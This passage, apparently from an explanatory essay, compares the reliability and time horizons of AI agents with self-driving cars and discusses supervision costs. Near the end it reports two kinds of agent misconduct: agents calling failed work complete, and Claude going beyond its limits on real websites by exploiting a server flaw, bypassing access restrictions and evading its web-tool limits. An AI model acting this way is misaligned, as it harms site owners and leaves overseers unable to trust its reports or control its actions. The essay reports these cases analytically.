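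A time horizon that is more than adequate for a coding assistant can be far too short for a driverless car. In 2016 Waymo's test drivers in California took over about once every 5,100 miles. At 30 miles an hour, METR's formula converts that to a time horizon of about 118 hours, roughly 35 times the 200 minutes at the top of METR's range for software, mathematics and science questions. Waymo still kept drivers in its cars, whereas programmers have found AI with much shorter horizons useful.

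Driving was also the only skill in the comparison that METR measured with data from real-world use. For the others it used benchmarks, which are easy to run and score, so developers can readily train systems to do well on them. Tesla's progress may have been slower because of something about driving, or progress on any skill may look this slow when measured outside a test. METR's figures don't show which explanation is right.

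### How reliability changes the time horizon

A 50% chance of success is useful only if someone can catch the failures. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also calculated how long a task systems can complete 80% of the time, which was about one-fifth as long as the 50% length. The formula gives the same answer when *β* is 0.6. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* also warns that the horizon depends strongly on the required reliability.

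The table extends the formula to higher standards for a system with an eight-hour horizon. The last column uses a simpler assumption, that the system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, with METR's curve | Longest task, with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 37 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
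| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 42 seconds |

These figures are extrapolations, and the exact values in the bottom rows are unreliable. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. But both columns show why an agent that succeeds at day-long tasks half the time may still be unfit to do a five-minute job unsupervised.

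The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long each step in the march of nines takes. On METR's curve, each extra nine of reliability shortens the horizon about 14-fold, so a system needs nearly four doublings to add a nine on tasks of the same length. At one doubling every four months, this takes about 15 months. With Tesla's 20-month doubling and a constant failure rate, it takes five and a half years. Karpathy's recollection works out to about two years per nine, so the disengagement data may understate how quickly FSD improved.

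Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability. They gave each AI agent every task five times, also tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time in some runs. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 165 tasks that involved web research and files and the other with 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking.

Over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in the broader tasks. Agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. They also still succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not always at identifying which tasks they would fail.

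Part of this flat result comes from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Over five attempts, an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. A new model that solves a hard task three times out of five is more useful than an old one that never solves it, but it scores far worse on consistency. The measure is sensible for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task, but it is a poor guide to whether agents are becoming more useful to people who can check their work.

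Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a bad replacement for a person but a good assistant to one, because the person reviews its work before anything happens. They think this is why coding assistants spread widely while still unreliable. Similarly, Tesla sold a supervised system that drove millions of miles long before it could offer a driverless one.

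METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times used to measure horizons are closer to those of a new employee or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the job well. A system with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Proofs, code and open-ended research in 2026

Developers did not need to deploy their systems widely before making the mathematical advances of 2026. Some of the proofs came from models that only the developer's own staff could use. Public products may have helped indirectly by bringing in money for computing power, but developers did not have to collect data from users before producing the next proof. This is strong evidence against applying the self-driving timetable to work that a computer can check.

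Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they never claimed that every task depends on deployment. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results, and see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. They want to know which kind of task AI research is, because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI automating its own development.

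Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference, and gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments and full web access. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

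The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents chose directions similar to the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. Each finished with time left and more than half its model budget unspent. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

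Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped run the experiment, so it isn't independent support for their view. They have released the reviews and much of the other material so others can judge them. Developers have since brought out stronger models, and the experiment doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

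The experiment helps show what kind of obstacle open-ended research presents. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and those systems identified many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents made poor use of this criticism, mostly responding by adding caveats, so a better checker would not have been enough.

Failed research papers hurt nobody, so safety doesn't limit how many of them a company can produce. It could run 1,000 such projects side by side in six days for $3 million in model fees. Judging the results would take longer. If each paper took two days to review, one expert would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years. Expert judgement is scarce, as road miles were, but a company can buy more of it at once, and 100 experts could finish the reviews in a month.

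Other failures are harder to notice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, reports a test of ten models in the same coding tool. In 641 of 849 failed runs, or about three quarters, the agent reported the work as complete. About 70 remote staff can support thousands of Waymo's cars because the cars request help when uncertain. If agents report most of their failed work as complete, a company can't supervise them with so few people, because somebody has to check everything.

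### When practice itself does damage

Even testing an office agent can affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. It also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool.

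*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, although the company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. This is a small example of Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism, because errors in the outside world led a developer to restrict the testing that might have revealed more errors.

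The restriction is much milder than the one that ended Cruise's driverless service. Anthropic imposed it on itself and can reverse it, and it covers internal evaluations rather than customers' use of Claude. Engineers can also build copies of websites for agents to practise on, which is far easier than simulating a street realistically because a website is already software. But they have to think to include broken forms and badly protected servers, just as the designers of a traffic simulator have to think to include construction zones.

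Software-only AI can also reach the real world by accident during practice, whereas a car in a simulator can't end up on a public road. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a configuration error connected supposedly offline tests to the internet, and that Claude gained access to real systems while its instructions described a simulation.

Office agents can also gain experience under supervision, with a person approving each email or payment before it goes out. This is equivalent to supervised miles, and companies can collect huge amounts of it because customers do the supervising. The data has the same weakness as Tesla's, because when someone rejects a bad payment, the developer learns that the agent made a mistake but not whether it would have noticed and corrected the mistake alone.
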